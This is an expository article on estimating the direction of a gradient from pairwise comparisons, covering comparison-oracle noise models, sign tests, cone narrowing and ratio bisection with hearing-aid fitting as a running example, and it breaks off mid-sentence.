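# Estimating preferred directions from pairwise comparisons

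## What a comparison can and cannot reveal about an objective

Optimisation from pairwise comparisons is the part of mathematical optimisation in which a learner searches for options that increase a quantity an agent wants to maximise. The learner never sees the value of this quantity and can only ask which of two options the agent prefers. Psychologists began the statistical study of such comparisons in the 1920s, and scientists and engineers have ranked trials to find good parameter settings since the early days of digital computing. Much of the recent theory concerns the direction in which a small change to the current option increases the quantity fastest.

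Fitting a hearing aid is one small example. A listener can vary two settings, the amplification of low and high frequencies, which are roughly the bass and treble of a stereo. Few people could give a setting a meaningful score out of 100, but most can say which of two sound samples is better. Hearing-aid studies have relied on paired comparison for nearly half a century because it is simple and puts little load on auditory memory, according to *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* (Tasnim, Ni and colleagues, 2024). *Interactive fitting of hearing aids* (Houben and Dreschler, 2007) reports a test of an automated version on eleven listeners. A program chose each new sample based on the answers so far and arrived at a setting for bass and treble in about five minutes. Adding a third adjustable setting raised the time to about twelve minutes.

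### The objective and its slope

The learner can vary a list of numbers x, here the two gains in decibels. The length of this list is the dimension d. The objective, or utility, is a function f that assigns a number to every x, with larger numbers for options the agent likes better.

Suppose that at the present setting an extra decibel of bass raises utility at a rate of 3, and an extra decibel of treble raises it at a rate of 4. These rates together form the gradient, ∇f(x) = (3, 4). The directional derivative along a unit vector u is the rate at which f changes when one moves from x along u, and it equals ⟨∇f(x), u⟩: multiply matching coordinates and add. Bass alone gives 3 and treble alone gives 4, while the mixture u = (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. No unit vector does better, because the directional derivative is the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between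 the gradient and u. The preferred direction is therefore the gradient divided by its length,

n(x) = ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖,

which here is (0.6, 0.8), and the length, 5, is the rate of improvement along it. Where the gradient is zero the formula breaks down and there is no such direction to find. Many theorems exclude the case by assuming a minimum slope, a lower bound on the gradient's length.

A comparison involves two points, but a gradient describes the slope at only one, so theorems also need a limit on how quickly the gradient can change between them. The usual assumption is that the objective f is smooth with constant L, meaning that ‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ L‖y − x‖ for all x and y. A larger L allows more curvature.

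The learner can get information about f only by querying a comparison oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings the learner cannot inspect. In the example, the oracle is the listener. Given x and y, the oracle returns a single bit, C(x, y), which is +1 if it picks y as the better option and −1 if it picks x. When the oracle makes no errors, C(x, y) is the sign of f(y) − f(x). Conventions for ties vary, and a coin toss works.

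### Why the gradient's length stays out of reach

Replacing f by 2f leaves every answer the same, because 2f(y) exceeds 2f(x) exactly when f(y) exceeds f(x). The gradient in the example becomes (6, 8), with length 10 instead of 5, but the preferred direction is still (0.6, 0.8). The same holds for any positive factor, so comparisons can determine at most the direction of the gradient, not its magnitude, as Richtárik and Mahran (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*.

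Any strictly increasing transformation of the utility, not just rescaling, leaves every answer unchanged. Let φ be a strictly increasing function of one variable, such as the exponential, and replace the agent's utility f(x) with φ(f(x)). The answers stay the same because φ preserves order. If φ has a positive derivative, the chain rule gives the new gradient as φ′(f(x)) ∇f(x), which is the old gradient times a positive factor that may differ from point to point. For example, the functions z and exp(z) rank every pair of points on the real line alike, although the first has slope 1 everywhere and the slope of the second grows without limit. Even exact answers are therefore not enough to determine the unit of utility or whether utility is steeper at one point than at another.

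Comparisons determine an objective up to a strictly increasing transformation. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) prove in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* that if two objectives f and g produce the same answer on every pair, then g = φ(f) for some strictly increasing φ. To construct φ, they pick any x with f(x) = t for each value t that f takes, and set φ(t) = g(x). The choice of x doesn't matter because points that tie under f also tie under g, and φ is strictly increasing because f and g agree on every strict preference.

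Their illustration uses three functions of the distance r from the origin. With signs flipped for an agent who maximises, they are −r, −log(1 + r), and a hybrid that equals the second up to r = 1 and the first beyond it. The first is concave, the second is not, and the hybrid jumps at r = 1. Under all three, points closer to the origin are better, so an algorithm that uses only comparisons would make the same queries and visit the same points. Concavity, smoothness and even continuity are therefore properties of the f an analyst chooses, not of the preferences. The optimality gap, the amount by which f at the returned point falls short of its maximum, also depends on that choice. A gap of 0.01 under f is a gap of 0.02 under 2f, and no comparison can distinguish f from 2f.

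One might still hope that a clever enough procedure, with enough questions, could estimate the gradient's length roughly. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, rule this out with two functions on the real line, f₁(z) = z and f₂(z) = 2z, whose gradients at zero are 1 and 2. Take any estimator, however many questions it asks, and let it toss coins and choose each question in the light of earlier answers. Its first question has the same distribution under f₁ as under f₂, since it has learned nothing yet. The answer is the same under both, hence so is the distribution of the second question, and so on to the final estimate g. But every number g satisfies

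(g − 1)² + (g − 2)² ≥ 1/2,

with equality at g = 1.5. The two mean squared errors therefore add up to at least 1/2, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more. The number of questions appears nowhere in the argument. Nor is there anything special about 1/4: with slopes 1 and M in place of 1 and 2, the same steps give an error of at least (M − 1)²/4, which is as large as one cares to make it.

A learner cannot tell from exact answers alone whether the gradient is zero. The functions z and z³ rank the points of the line identically, but their slopes at the origin are 1 and 0. A minimum slope is therefore an assumption about the chosen f that the learner cannot check from these answers.

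### The preferred direction as a perpendicular

All this relabelling leaves the preferred direction unchanged, and that direction is easy to picture. On a chart of bass against treble, the settings that the listener finds exactly as good as the present one, x, typically form a curve. With three controls they would form a surface, and in d dimensions a surface of dimension d − 1. This is the level set through x. Utility does not change along the level set, so the directional derivative along it is zero and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Of the two perpendicular directions, the preferred one points to the side with better settings.

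The chart resembles a contour map that keeps the lines and their order from worse to better but omits the heights. On an ordinary map, crowded contours mean steep ground only because each line marks a fixed rise, so the crowding is meaningless without the heights. An increasing transformation changes the heights but not the lines or their order. Scheinberg and Xiong start from the perpendicular, without appealing to a utility function. They then show that it coincides with the normalised gradient whenever the answers come from a smooth f with a non-zero gradient at x.

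They also show how flat the level set must be near x. Two balls of radius ‖∇f(x)‖/L touch it at x from opposite sides. Every point in one ball is at least as good as x, and every point in the other is no better. With a gradient of length 5 and L = 1, the balls have a radius of 5 decibels. At scales much smaller than that, the level set is nearly flat, and a learner can find its perpendicular by asking which nearby points are better than x. Doubling f doubles both the gradient and L, so the radius stays the same, as it should, because the agent's preferences haven't changed.

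The perpendicular depends on how one measures distance between options. If treble is counted in steps of two decibels, the gradient in the example becomes (3, 8), and steepest ascent adds 16 decibels of treble for every 3 of bass instead of 4. Rescaling the settings therefore changes the preferred direction, although rescaling the utility does not. The choice of coordinates may also affect which settings listeners choose. Houben and Dreschler let the same people adjust either bass and treble or overall volume and "sound colour", two pairs of controls that can reach exactly the same amplification. The five hearing-impaired listeners ended with significantly more gain under the first pair. With so few people, this is only suggestive, and the experimenters suspected that the difference came from what listeners heard while making each adjustment.

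A learner uses estimated directions for normalised gradient ascent. From x, it moves to x + s·n̂, where n̂ is the estimate of n(x) and s is a step length it chooses, and then repeats the process.

### Exact, bounded-error and smooth answers

Real judges make mistakes. In about half of Houben and Dreschler's measurements the listener could not tell the final setting from the one at the start, and a preference between two sounds that seem identical is little more than a guess. Chen and colleagues set out three standard models, which differ in the probability that the oracle picks the better of two options x and y of unequal utility:

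- exact comparison: the probability is 1;
- bounded-error comparison: the probability is at least p, for some fixed p above 1/2;
- smooth comparison: the probability is 1/2 + Φ(|f(y) − f(x)|), where Φ is a smooth odd function, so that Φ(0) = 0, with a positive slope at zero.

A bounded-error oracle answers each comparison correctly with probability at least p > 1/2, however close the two values are. The learner can therefore reduce errors by repeating a comparison and taking the majority answer. If each answer is right with probability 0.7, the majority of three is right with probability 0.784. The number of repetitions needed to make a wrong majority as rare as the learner wants is of order 1/(p − 1/2)², times a logarithmic factor. The errors must be independent, so repetition does not help with a listener who always favours the second sample. An exact oracle also meets the bounded-error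 condition, with p = 1, so the two-function proof covers both models.

Smooth comparisons behave differently near a tie, where the answer approaches a fair coin toss. The link function, 1/2 + Φ(t), gives the probability that the agent prefers y when f(y) exceeds f(x) by t. Its steepness at zero, γ = Φ′(0), is the link slope, and it measures how decisively a judge separates options that are almost equally good. Two link functions dominate the literature. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952,

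P(y preferred to x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4γ(f(y) − f(x)))).

The common textbook form has no factor in front of the difference, which amounts to γ = 1/4. The older model comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927. Thurstone started from the observation that the same person, faced with the same pair on different occasions, gives different answers. He inferred that the impression an item makes fluctuates, and chose his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In the simplest case the impressions of x and y are f(x) and f(y) plus independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, and the judge reports whichever impression is higher. The difference of two such errors has standard deviation √2·σ, so

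P(y preferred to x) = N((f(y) − f(x)) / (√2·σ)),

where N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The link slope is then γ = 1/(2√π·σ): the noisier the impressions, the flatter the link.

The probabilities of a correct answer below are for γ = 1/4 in both smooth models and p = 0.7 for the bounded-error oracle.

| Difference in utility | Exact | Bounded-error | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
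|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | at least 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.895 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at least 0.7 | 0.622 | 0.623 |
| 0.1 | 1 | at least 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The two smooth models differ noticeably only when one option is clearly better. Near a tie, both are approximately 1/2 plus γ times the difference, so the choice between them hardly matters to a learner who compares nearby points.

A single condition can span these cases. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, require the answer to be right with probability at least

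1/2 + min{δ₀, μ|f(y) − f(x)|^(κ−1)},

for constants δ₀ and μ above zero and κ at least 1. Setting κ = 1 removes the dependence on the difference and gives bounded-error comparison, while Thurstone's normal errors satisfy the condition with κ = 2. It is only a floor, however, and an exact oracle clears it too. The smooth model fixes the probability itself, so that the frequency of each answer carries information about the size of the difference, which exact answers lack. All of these models presuppose one f behind the answers, and a panel of judges who disagree need not have one.

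### Early history

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting and had no interest in searching for the best specimen. The search methods came from elsewhere. *Direct search methods* (Lewis, Torczon and Trosset, 2000) recounts how Enrico Fermi and Nicholas Metropolis fitted physical parameters to scattering data on the Maniac, an early computer at Los Alamos. They varied one parameter at a time by a fixed step, checked only whether the fit had improved, and halved the step when no change helped. In 1957 the statistician George Box proposed a similar routine for improving industrial processes where trained staff were scarce. *From Evolutionary Operation to Parallel Direct Search* (Torczon and Trosset) explains that his suggestions led other statisticians to algorithms that rely exclusively on comparing function values. Robert Hooke and T. A. Jeeves coined the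 name "direct search" in 1961. The most famous direct search method, Nelder–Mead, came in the mid-1960s from two statisticians at Britain's National Vegetable Research Station (Wright, *Nelder, Mead, and the Other Simplex Method*). It keeps a small cluster of trial points (a triangle when there are two settings), ranks them, and typically replaces the worst with its reflection through the others.

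*Optimization by Direct Search* (Kolda, Lewis and Torczon, 2003) reports that mathematicians had largely lost interest in direct search methods by the early 1970s because the methods lacked a coherent analysis, but practitioners kept using them. In 1986 one group of practitioners, Harry Levitt and co-workers, brought the methods back to psychology by adapting the simplex search to listeners' paired judgments of hearing-aid settings. In 2012 Jamieson and colleagues formally defined the one-bit answer under the name "function comparison oracle" and proved bounds on how many such answers a search needs. Their motivating examples included fitting hearing aids and prescription lenses, where the specialist asks "better or worse?"

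## Reading the sign of a slope from one comparison

To learn whether the objective rises or falls along a unit vector v, the learner picks a probe distance h and compares the current point x with x + hv. If x + hv is better, the learner takes this as a sign that the objective rises along v, and if it is worse, as a sign that it falls. An optician does the same in one dimension by swapping in a slightly stronger lens and asking, "Better or worse?" Methods that estimate a whole preferred direction repeat this comparison with different choices of v.

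The learner wants to know the slope at x, which is the directional derivative s = ⟨∇f(x), v⟩. But the answer to a comparison depends on the utility f at two separate points, and the slope may change between them. Smoothness limits how much this change can affect the answer.

### What one answer guarantees

If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, then after moving a distance t along v the slope lies somewhere between s − Lt and s + Lt. Adding up these slopes from t = 0 to t = h gives

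hs − Lh²/2 ≤ f(x + hv) − f(x) ≤ hs + Lh²/2.

Suppose the answer is "better". The middle term is then at least zero, so the right-hand side is too, and dividing by h gives s ≥ −Lh/2. If the answer is "worse", the left-hand side is at most zero and s ≤ Lh/2. Now let Δ be the error in the slope that the learner can tolerate, and set h = 2Δ/L. The result is the sign test in the form that Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, use:

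- "better" implies s ≥ −Δ;
- "worse" implies s ≤ Δ.

This is a little weaker than "better means rising", because either answer can occur when the slope is between −Δ and Δ. Outside this uncertain band, the answer always has the right sign. *Smooth Convex Optimization using Sub-Zeroth-Order Oracles* (Karabag, Neary and Topcu, 2021) describes an oracle that returns the sign of the slope itself, and notes that a comparison approaches this oracle as h shrinks to zero. The inequality guarantees the right sign for any h below 2|s|/L.

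A probe that is too long gives the wrong sign even when every answer is exact. Suppose the slope along v is 0.1 and a step of length h changes utility by 0.1h − h²/2, so that L = 1. At h = 0.1 utility rises by 0.005, and the learner correctly concludes that the objective rises. At h = 0.2 the two points tie. For every h above 0.2, the step goes past the maximum and ends below the starting utility, so the answer is "worse" although the slope is positive. The guarantee still holds, because at h = 0.5 "worse" implies only that the slope is at most 0.25, which is true. The learner would be wrong to infer that the slope is negative. The example also shows that the limit 2|s|/L cannot be relaxed, since it equals 0.2 here.

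### Why the gradient must not be too short

The relevant quantity for finding a direction is the cosine of the angle between v and the preferred direction n, which is s divided by the length of the gradient. The uncertain band for this cosine runs from −Lh/(2‖∇f(x)‖) to +Lh/(2‖∇f(x)‖). In the hearing-aid example, with gradient (3, 4), L = 1 and a probe of one decibel, the band ends at ±0.1, so only directions within about six degrees of the level set can give the wrong sign. If the gradient had length 0.1 instead of 5, the band would end at ±5. Every possible cosine would lie inside it, so the answer would give no information about the direction.

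A minimum slope rules this out. If the gradient has length at least m, a probe distance of h = 2τm/L keeps the error in the cosine below any chosen τ. Tao and colleagues point out that the minimum slope affects only the probe distance, not the number of comparisons. So with exact answers, a cautious guess at m only shortens the probe.

The choice of f affects h only through the ratio m/L, and Scheinberg and Xiong remove f. They prove the sign test with r in place of ‖∇f(x)‖/L, where r is the largest radius for which two balls can touch at x, one containing only better points and the other only worse points. If the answer is "better", the cosine between v and n must be at least −h/(2r), because otherwise the probe x + hv would land inside the ball of worse points. The same argument with the ball of better points covers the answer "worse".

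In the one-variable example, the points better than x form an interval of length 0.2, so r = 0.1. Scheinberg and Xiong show that in one dimension a single comparison finds the direction whenever h is below 2r, which is again 0.2. Their result also covers some cases that a minimum slope excludes, such as z³ at the origin, where the slope is zero but r is infinite, so a probe of any length gives the right direction.

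### A third point on the line

When a single comparison returns "worse", the learner cannot tell a falling objective from a probe that overshot. Karabag and colleagues add a point on the opposite side and compare x with both x + hv and x − hv. If utility increases from x − hv through x to x + hv, their routine reports a rise, and if it decreases, a fall. Otherwise it returns "unknown". (The printed pseudocode has the inequalities for the second case the wrong way round.)

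For a concave objective, this rule never reports a wrong sign, for any h and L. A concave function lies on or below its tangent, so f(x + hv) ≤ f(x) + hs, and s must be positive if x + hv is better than x. Likewise, s must be negative if x − hv is better than x. The two points cannot both be better than x, so the only other possibility, ignoring ties, is that both are worse. In that case, applying the sign test to v and to −v gives |s| ≤ Lh/2.

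An "unknown" result is therefore useful, because it means either v is nearly perpendicular to the gradient or the gradient is short. Karabag and colleagues set such directions aside and look for the gradient in the remaining dimensions. The table shows the results of both tests on the earlier example, where the true slope is 0.1.

| Probe distance h | Change at x + hv | Change at x − hv | Two points | Three points |
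|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.400 | −0.600 | falls (wrong) | unknown |
| 0.5 | −0.075 | −0.175 | falls (wrong) | unknown |
| 0.25 | −0.006 | −0.056 | falls (wrong) | unknown |
| 0.125 | +0.005 | −0.020 | rises | rises |

Comparing the origin with a point on each side takes a second comparison per direction, and the benefit depends on concavity. For example, f(z) = z³ − 0.1z has utilities −0.9, 0 and 0.9 at −1, 0 and +1. These are in increasing order, yet the slope at the origin is −0.1. If the objective is smooth but not concave, ordered answers guarantee only that the slope s is at least −Lh/2, a bound the learner already had from comparing two points.

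### Choosing the probe distance when L is unknown

The formula h = 2Δ/L requires L, which many methods assume is known. For instance, the recent method of Richtárik and Mahran needs both L and a bound on the distance from the starting point to an optimum.

In theory, if the answers are exact, h can be made extremely small without requiring more comparisons. Richtárik and Mahran assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, and a listener cannot hear a difference of a hundredth of a decibel. When judges make more mistakes on close pairs, a small h also leads to more wrong answers, an effect worked out in the section on noise. Even with exact answers, two-point comparisons never show whether the chosen h was small enough.

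Scheinberg and Xiong use the third point to find the sign without L. They start from any h, compare x with x + hv and x − hv, and halve h until one end is at least as good as x. They then take the objective to rise towards that end. In the table, a search starting at h = 1 finds the correct sign after three halvings and eight comparisons.

The search is valid whenever the options at least as good as x form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two such options is also at least as good as x. This condition is weaker than concavity and, unlike concavity, still holds after any increasing transformation of f. A convex set with a smooth boundary lies on one side of its tangent plane at x, so the direction from x to any point in the set is at most 90 degrees from the preferred direction. An answer of "better" is then exact, with no uncertain band. For z³ − 0.1z, the better options do not form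 a convex set, and a search started at h = 1 would stop immediately with the wrong sign.

How long the search takes depends on the direction. It needs at most

log₂( h / (r·|⟨n, v⟩|) )

halvings, rounded up, where h is the starting distance. In the example this is log₂ 10, or four after rounding. The bound grows without limit as v approaches the level set, and along a direction exactly tangent to a curved level set both ends can stay worse forever. Scheinberg and Xiong draw their directions at random, which makes an exact tangent an event of probability zero. When they estimate a whole direction, they carry the shortened h over from one probe to the next and never lengthen it again, so the halvings add only a logarithmic term to the total. The larger expense is the comparison on the second side, which roughly doubles the cost in high dimension.

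### Testing a proposed direction

Sometimes the learner already has a candidate direction c, perhaps one that worked at the previous point, and only needs to know whether it is still good. Tao and colleagues give a test for this, and the number of comparisons it needs doesn't grow with the dimension d. They assume that the slope is at least some minimum and that the distance between c and the preferred direction n is either at most ε or more than 2ε, for some ε below 1/√2. If the distance falls between these thresholds, the test may return either result.

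The vector n is the sum of a part along c and a part w perpendicular to c. If c is within ε of n, w has length at most ε. If c is more than 2ε from n, w has length at least √2·ε, unless n points almost opposite to c. The test has to distinguish these two cases by the length of w.

A random sideways probe is no use by itself. Draw a unit vector u at random among the directions perpendicular to c. The objective is as likely to rise along u as to fall, however long w is. Tao and colleagues therefore tilt the probe slightly backwards, against c, and use the direction of

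u − a·c, with a = ε / √((d − 1)(1 − ε²)).

If c is roughly right, the tilt moves the probe slightly downhill, by about ε/√(d − 1) relative to the gradient's length. The sideways part contributes ⟨u, w⟩, which can have either sign and has a typical size of ‖w‖/√(d − 1). When w is short, this contribution seldom outweighs the tilt, so most probes come out worse, but it does so more often as w gets longer. Both effects shrink at the same rate as d grows, so the share of "worse" answers hardly depends on d. If n points away from c, the backward tilt goes uphill, and that share drops to about a half or lower.

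Tao and colleagues prove that the expected share of "worse" answers is at least 4/5 when c is within ε, and at most 31/40 when it is beyond 2ε. The test accepts c if the observed share is at least 63/80, the midpoint of these bounds. Each bound is only 1/80 from the midpoint, so the share has to be measured precisely. The test uses 3,516 comparisons (3,200 ln 3, rounded up), which makes its result correct with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the test and taking the majority result raises that probability.

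The probe distance also depends on the dimension d. The gradient's component along a random probe is small, so the uncertain band has to be narrow, and Tao and colleagues set Δ = εm/(25√2·d). With d = 100, ε = 0.2 and m = L = 1, the probe is about 0.0001 long.

Randomness is essential here, because a deterministic test, one that always asks the same next question after the same answers, needs at least d − 1 comparisons. To prove this, Tao and colleagues run such a test on a linear objective whose gradient is exactly c. Each comparison tests the slope along one line. If the test makes only d − 2 comparisons, their lines and c cannot span the whole space, so some unit vector t is perpendicular to c and to all of those lines. Changing the gradient to the direction of c + 3εt changes none of the answers, so the test returns the same verdict. But for ε below 1/10 the new direction is more than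 2ε from c, so the verdict must be wrong in one of the two cases. This construction fails against random comparisons, because t cannot be chosen in advance to be perpendicular to all of their lines. Tao and colleagues also give a deterministic test that uses a number of comparisons proportional to d, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

In their experiments, both tests were right in every trial. They ran 100 trials for each of d = 10, 50 and 100, with ε = 0.2 and candidates at 0.95ε (just inside ε) or 2.05ε (just outside 2ε). This result is expected for the randomised test, because a normal approximation puts the share of "worse" answers at about 0.86 for the near candidates and 0.68 for the far ones, and 3,516 comparisons measure a share to within about 0.01.

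At these sizes, however, the randomised test took more comparisons than estimating the entire direction to the same accuracy. Tao and colleagues needed about 930 comparisons to estimate the direction at d = 100, roughly nine per dimension. At that rate, the test needs fewer comparisons only above about 380 dimensions. Much of the 3,516 comes from loose bounds in the proof. In high dimension, the least favourable shares are nearer 0.84 and 0.69, and with a threshold midway between them, about a hundred comparisons would give the same guarantee.

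## Finding a direction by successive halving

A sign test along v halves the possible directions. If the objective rises, the preferred direction n lies within 90 degrees of v, and if it falls, n lies more than 90 degrees away. With two settings, the learner can use these tests to find n by bisection. In the hearing-aid example, with gradient (3, 4), one comparison shows that more bass helps and another that more treble helps, so n lies between pure bass (0 degrees) and pure treble (90 degrees). The learner then tests the direction (−1, 1)/√2, which trades bass for treble. Utility rises, so n lies above 45 degrees. The next comparison splits the remaining range at 67.5 degrees, and each later one halves it again. After ten comparisons in all, the range is 0.35 degrees wide and contains the true angle, 53.1 degrees.

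In d dimensions, a well-placed question can still halve the set of remaining directions. But after a few dozen cuts this set is a cone with many flat sides, and it is hard to calculate where to cut next. Practical methods therefore keep a simpler description of the set. The methods below assume exact answers and a probe distance so short that the sign test can err only for directions almost tangent to the level set.

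### Narrowing a cone

Karabag and colleagues enclose the remaining directions in a round cone, described by an axis p and a half-angle γ. One comparison along any axis gives the first cone, a half-space with γ = 90 degrees. Each round then has three steps:

1. Choose d − 1 unit vectors u₂, …, u_d that are perpendicular to p and to each other, and find the sign sᵢ of the slope along each.
2. These signs single out one sector of the cone. Its corners are p itself and the vectors wᵢ = cos γ · p + sᵢ sin γ · uᵢ.
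3. Average the d corners and scale the result to length 1. This is the new axis, and the new half-angle is the angle between it and any of the wᵢ.

In three dimensions, for example, the first round identifies one octant of space. The new axis is the octant's diagonal, and the half-angle falls from 90 to 54.7 degrees.

Karabag and colleagues prove that each round multiplies sin γ by at most √(1 − 1/d). Reducing the direction error to ε therefore takes about 2d ln(1/ε) rounds of d comparisons each, or about 2d² ln(1/ε) comparisons in total. At fixed ε, this total grows as d². Tao and colleagues give d² log d at fixed accuracy, but the log d arises because Karabag and colleagues' optimisation method needs an angle of about 1/(2d), which shrinks as the dimension grows. Using real comparisons instead of slope signs roughly doubles the total, because the routine probes both sides of x. The routine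 may also need up to d extra rounds to set aside directions whose sign stays unknown.

The method discards most of the information in the answers. In a narrow cone, the d − 1 signs pick out one of 2^(d−1) equal sectors. But the sector's corners are far apart, so a round cone that encloses it must be nearly as wide as the old one. In high dimension the new cone still contains about 61 percent of the directions in the old one, so a full round of comparisons eliminates fewer directions than a single ideal cut, which would eliminate half. Karabag and colleagues acknowledge that the method is suboptimal for narrow cones and suggest treating them differently. The section on trading partners uses cone refinement with accepted and rejected offers as the answers.

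### Searching for ratios

The ratios between a gradient's components determine its direction, and a learner can search for each ratio separately. Chenyi Zhang and Tongyang Li proposed this in 2024, and Gasnikov, Alkousa and colleagues (2024), in *On Quasi-Convex Smooth Optimization Problems by a Comparison Oracle*, restate the algorithm in full:

1. Find the sign of the slope along each of the d axes, and flip axes where necessary so that the objective rises along all of them.
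2. Find the steepest axis. The objective rises along e₁ − e₂ if the first slope is larger and falls if the second is. Compare the winner with the third axis, and so on, for d − 1 comparisons.
3. Call the steepest slope g*. For every other axis i, the ratio gᵢ/g* lies between 0 and 1. Along α·e* − eᵢ, the slope has the sign of αg* − gᵢ, which is positive exactly when α is larger than the ratio. Find the ratio by bisection on α.

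Suppose the gradient is proportional to (5, 3, −1). Three comparisons give the signs +, + and −. After the learner flips the third axis, the slopes are 5, 3 and 1, and two more comparisons show that the first is the largest. The learner still has to find the ratios 3/5 = 0.6 and 1/5 = 0.2. It searches for the first as follows.

| α | 5α − 3 | Answer | The ratio lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | worse | 0.5 and 1 |
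| 0.75 | 0.75 | better | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 0.125 | better | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | −0.1875 | worse | 0.5625 and 0.625 |

Four more comparisons, at α = 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.1875, place the other ratio between 0.1875 and 0.25. The learner takes the midpoints, 0.594 and 0.219, and flips the third axis back. This gives (1, 0.594, −0.219), or (0.845, 0.502, −0.185) after scaling to length 1. The true direction is (0.845, 0.507, −0.169). The direction error is 0.017, just under one degree, after 13 comparisons. (In the algorithm as Gasnikov and colleagues print it, the first move of α goes the wrong way after either answer.)

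A probe of finite length does little harm here, because the sign test can err only when αg* is very close to gᵢ, and α is then already a good estimate of the ratio. A mistake by the judge is more serious. If the judge had wrongly answered "better" at α = 0.5, the search would have continued between 0 and 0.5. All later answers would have moved the estimate up, and it would have settled at 0.5 however many more questions the learner asked.

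The number of bisections per ratio depends on the dimension because the errors in the ratios accumulate. If each of the d − 1 ratios is off by δ, the direction can be off by about δ√(d − 1), so each ratio must be accurate to about ε/√d. Starting from an interval of length 1, finding each ratio takes about log₂(√d/ε) bisections, and the total is of order d log(d/ε). With the constants in the published algorithm, a learner needs 1,783 comparisons for d = 100 and ε = 0.2.

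### Removing the extra logarithm

Tao and colleagues reduce the total number of comparisons to order d log(1/ε) by using the fact that the ratios cannot all be large. Suppose the first axis makes an angle with n whose cosine is at least 1/10. The squares of the other components add up to less than 1, so the squares of their ratios to the first add up to less than 100. In high dimension, most of the ratios must then be at most about 1/√d, so searching the whole interval from 0 to 1 is unnecessary. Narrowing an interval of length about 1/√d to an accuracy of about ε/√d takes only about log₂(1/ε) bisections, because the factor √d cancels.

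The usual axes may not include a suitable one. If all the components are equal, each axis has a cosine of only 1/√d. Tao and colleagues construct a better axis by drawing a random frame, which is a set of d perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_d in a uniformly random orientation. One comparison per vector gives its sign, and the learner flips the vectors along which the objective falls. The rough direction is then

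u = (v₁ + … + v_d)/√d.

The cosine between u and n is the sum of the absolute components of n in this frame, divided by √d. In a random frame, each component behaves like a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√d, so the cosine is near √(2/π), or 0.80, and u is about 37 degrees from n after only d comparisons. In a fixed frame, the cosine could be as low as 1/√d, which happens if n lies along one of the axes. The proof guarantees a cosine of at least 1/10 with probability at least 2/3. This is far below the typical value because the proof uses only the average cosine, which is above 0.7 in high dimension.

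The learner now rotates the axes so that u comes first, and finds the signs of the components along the other d − 1 axes. For each of these axes, it tests whether the ratio is below 1/√d, then 2/√d, then 4/√d, until the answer is yes at some bound ℓ/√d. It then bisects the interval from −ℓ/√d to ℓ/√d until the interval is shorter than ε/(4√d). The interval includes negative values because the sign test may have given the wrong sign for a very small component.

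The bisection takes log₂(8ℓ/ε) comparisons, rounded up. A few ratios may have a large ℓ, but the sum of ℓ² over all ratios is at most of order d. Large values of ℓ therefore add at most order d comparisons in total to the doubling and bisection steps, and the whole procedure takes order d log(1/ε) comparisons.

To succeed with probability above 2/3, the learner repeats the whole procedure with a target of ε/3 and returns any estimate that lies within 2ε/3 of at least half of the estimates. If more than half of the runs succeeded, this estimate is within 2ε/3 of a successful one, which is within ε/3 of n. The proof uses 83 runs to keep the failure probability to at most 1 percent.

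### What the search costs in practice

No such repetition was necessary in the experiments of Tao and colleagues. They used three test functions:

- a quadratic bowl in a random orientation, with curvatures spread evenly from 1 to 10;
- a sparse quadratic, in which only the first ten coordinates have an appreciable effect;
- the extended Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley.

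With ε = 0.2 and d = 100, the method used an average of 930, 922 and 926 comparisons over 100 trials, and the error was below ε in every trial. The closeness of the three averages is unsurprising, since different gradients look much alike in a random frame. It is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform in an optimisation run, where the gradient may become very short.

On the Rosenbrock function in 100 dimensions, they also varied the target.

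| Target ε | Average comparisons | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 926 | 0.0072 |
| 0.1 | 1,025 | 0.0036 |
| 0.05 | 1,125 | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | 1,321 | 0.00045 |

Halving the target adds about 99 comparisons, one more bisection for each of the 99 ratios. The steps of the algorithm also account for the total at ε = 0.2. The rough direction takes 100 comparisons and the signs take 99. If the rough direction has its typical cosine of 0.8, the doubling stage takes about 120 and the bisections take about 610.

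Tao and colleagues then measured the cost on a grid of ten dimensions and ten targets, and fitted the formula

Q ≈ 1.38 d ln(1/ε) + 7.06 d − 1.41 ln(1/ε) − 5.28,

which explains 99.9 percent of the variation in the average number of comparisons Q. The first coefficient is close to 1/ln 2, or 1.44, the value one would expect if every halving of ε cost one comparison per dimension. At moderate accuracy the second term is larger. In 100 dimensions it contributes 706 comparisons whatever the target, while the first contributes 222 at ε = 0.2.

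Much of that fixed overhead comes from a cautious stopping rule, which protects against the case in which the errors in all the ratios are as large as possible. As a result, the average error at ε = 0.2 was 28 times smaller than the target. Stopping every bisection four steps earlier would increase the error about sixteenfold, to roughly 0.12. This would still meet the target on average and save about 400 of the 926 comparisons, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

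### Collecting perpendicular directions

Scheinberg and Xiong search for directions in which the objective does not change. In d dimensions, the level set has d − 1 mutually perpendicular tangent directions, and any direction perpendicular to all of them must be n or −n.

Their basic step takes place in a plane spanned by two perpendicular unit vectors a and b. On the circle of unit vectors in this plane, the slope is positive on one half and negative on the other, and it is zero at two opposite points in between. The learner compares x with x + ha and x − ha. If both probes are better or both are worse, a is already almost tangent to the level set, and the step ends. Otherwise one of a and −a points uphill and the other downhill. A comparison along b then narrows the crossing point to a quarter of the circle, and each further comparison halves the arc. After T halvings, the midpoint y of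 the arc satisfies

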